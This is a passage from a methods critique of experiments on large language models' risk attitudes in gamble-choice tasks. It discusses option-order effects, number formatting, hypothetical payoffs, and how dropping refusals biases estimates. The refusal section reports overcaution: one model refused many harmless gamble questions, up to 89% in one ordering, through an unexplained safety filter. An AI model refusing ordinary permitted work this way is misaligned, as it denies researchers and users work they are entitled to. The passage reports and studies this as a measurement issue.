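The near-zero results for the other models have two limits. The ladder moves in one-token steps, so it can miss small shifts in preference. The figures for phrasing and added sentences also leave out the most variable fifth of the results. This matters for imitation because only two of the added sentences claimed that most people choose the sure amount or the gamble, and the results for both could be among those left out.

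Stability is also weak evidence of which rule a model follows. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models have become more stable because they calculate EV, which gives the same result however the prompt is worded. But a model that always picked the largest number would be just as stable.

Choices that have no obvious calculation may be more sensitive to wording. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade rather than as a routine replacement or a practical decision. The effect was largest when a model was close to indifferent, and written reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. If the same is true of gambles, wording will matter most near the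 switching point, where a ladder is most informative.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* shows each option first half the time. This prevents a habit of picking the first option from looking like a preference for gambling, but it also makes the model look less decisive. Suppose a model follows EV in 70% of its answers and picks the first option in the rest. Averaged over both orders, it gambles 85% of the time when the gamble has the higher EV and 15% when it has the lower one. Reporting results for each order separately would reveal the habit.

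### Refusals and other missing answers

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 but left it out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused every time it was asked to choose plain tokens for itself, and 69% of the time when asked to choose them for a person. It also refused 70% of the calls about an AI system's own situation and 33% of those about people. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of the nearly 36,000 calls they received.

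The order of the options had an especially large effect in the vignette about AI autonomy. Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Even some gambles with no story had refusal rates of up to 33%, which neither their EV nor their spread explained. The refusals came from a safety filter that returned no reasons, so they may have nothing to do with the model's attitude to risk.

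Dropping refusals can still bias an estimate of that attitude. Suppose a model would take the sure option 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, or 60% overall. With 1,000 calls in each order and the refusal rates above, the results would be:

| | Sure option first | Gamble first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Refusals | 10 | 890 | 900 |
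| Answers | 990 | 110 | 1,100 |
| Answers that take the sure option | 792 | 44 | 836 |

The sure option now gets 836 of 1,100 answers, or 76%. The refusals account for all of the extra 16 points, because nearly all the remaining answers are from the order that favours the sure option. Asking again until the model answers wouldn't necessarily help, because this could select for the same kinds of answers.

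Averaging the two orders with equal weight gives the correct 60%, but only if the refusals within each order are unrelated to what the model would have chosen. If the filter mostly blocks replies that favour the gamble, the average will still understate how often the model gambles. A safer method is to calculate the result twice, counting every refusal first as a gamble and then as a sure choice. In this example, this puts the true share of gambles between 42% and 87%.

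Smaller gaps in the data are worth checking in the same way. Payne excluded 2.3% of answers because software couldn't read them, and left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often declined to make military decisions. In one of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, GPT-4o chose neither option in 3.5% of its answers. They counted each of these as halfway between the two options, and found the same results when they removed them.

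Quality checks can also exclude the behaviour that an experiment is looking for. The pooled analysis of Mikaelson and colleagues drops any ladder whose certainty equivalent falls at one end, so it would drop a model that followed the size rule and gambled on every rung. The researchers couldn't calculate a baseline for Qwen3-8B, a small model, because it took the sure amount on every rung of some dollar ladders. Excluding such ladders is reasonable when estimating a switching point, but a study of simple rules should report how many models always gambled or never did.

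### Digits, decimals and round amounts

Rescaling amounts or changing their units changes how the numbers are written, and can add digits or make a round number uneven. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and a long number may be split into several, so the same amount written in two ways can reach the model as different sequences of tokens.

This complicates experiments on large stakes. When Mikaelson and colleagues increased the expected value of their dollar gamble from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's risk premium went from about zero to −8%. The premiums for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about −5% to −15%, and Sonnet 5's went from −10% to −24%. Those for Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed between −4% and 4% throughout.

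The experiment can't separate the effect of larger stakes from the effect of larger numbers in the prompt. Larger stakes could explain the growing caution, since people show a similar pattern, but the sure amounts also changed from numbers like 5.25 to numbers like 5,250,000.

In another set of gambles, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, valued an even chance of $8 or nothing at about $2.75, or 34% of the prize. It valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $65, or 16% of the prize. Both prizes are whole numbers, so a decimal point in the prize can't explain the difference, although the larger prize still has more digits.

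The 37 versions of the token prompt don't settle the matter, because they changed how the prompt wrote the probabilities but kept the payoffs at 20 and 0. A direct test would write a single amount in several ways:

| Form | Printed number | Digits | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 40 | 2 | none |
| $40.00 | 40 | 4 | decimal point |
| 4000 cents | 4,000 | 4 | none |
| 4,000 cents | 4,000 | 4 | comma |

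$40, $40.00, 4000 cents and 4,000 cents are all worth the same. If a model treats $40.00 like $40 but treats 4000 cents differently, the number of digits alone doesn't explain its choices. If its answers differ between 4000 cents and 4,000 cents, the comma affects them. The size rule and number-only EV both predict no difference between $40 and $40.00, or between 4000 cents and 4,000 cents.

An experimenter could also test whether a model's certainty equivalent jumps when the prize gains a digit. If the gamble is an 80% chance of $97, $99, $101 or $103, its EV rises by $1.60 with each increase in the prize. If the certainty equivalent rises much more between $99 and $101 than between the other prizes, the extra digit is probably influencing the model's choices. To detect the jump, the ladder of sure amounts would need steps well below $1.60.

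Uneven amounts such as $97 also make it harder for a model to recall a published answer, but they make the arithmetic harder. A researcher who uses them should therefore ask separately for the EVs, to check that the model can still calculate them.

### Hypothetical payoffs

Almost all these experiments offer payoffs that the model will never receive. Mikaelson and colleagues note that most people are more cautious with real money than with hypothetical payoffs. What would count as a real payoff is less clear for a language model, which has no savings and usually can't spend anything.

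A model's answer could therefore reflect its own attitude to risk (if it has one), its guess about what the user would want, or its prediction of what a typical person would do. Llama 4 Maverick's written reasoning contains evidence of such guessing. In plain dollar gambles, it treated the decision-maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and assumed one, which changed with the stakes. When a story supplied a decision-maker and a purpose, it no longer needed that assumption, which may be why stories made it almost risk-neutral.

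The sentences added in the stability tests included "The Tokens are hypothetical" and "The Tokens are real and will be tallied across rounds." The models had no way to check either statement, so any difference in their choices between the two would show an effect of the wording, not of real payoffs.

Questions written for people can also be ambiguous about the goal. The choices13k question quoted in *SimBench* says to maximise the dollars received, but it also promises a bonus of 10% of the reward, with nothing deducted for a negative reward. Suppose one machine pays a sure $5 and the other wins $40 or loses $50 with equal probability. The second machine has an EV of −$5, but its average bonus is $2, compared with 50 cents for the first. A worker who wants the largest bonus should therefore gamble, even though the stated goal favours the sure $5. Either answer is defensible for a model that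 receives no bonus.

Researchers can remove much of this ambiguity by stating in the prompt who benefits and what the goal is. If they tell the model to maximise the average amount, a correct answer shows that it can use EV, but not that it would do so without being told. They therefore need to test the prompt both with and without the goal.

Researchers could also use payoffs they can deliver, such as extra attempts at a task later in the same session. They would have to state in the prompt what each attempt is worth, because a model that expects to succeed on its first attempt has little reason to gamble for ten extra attempts.
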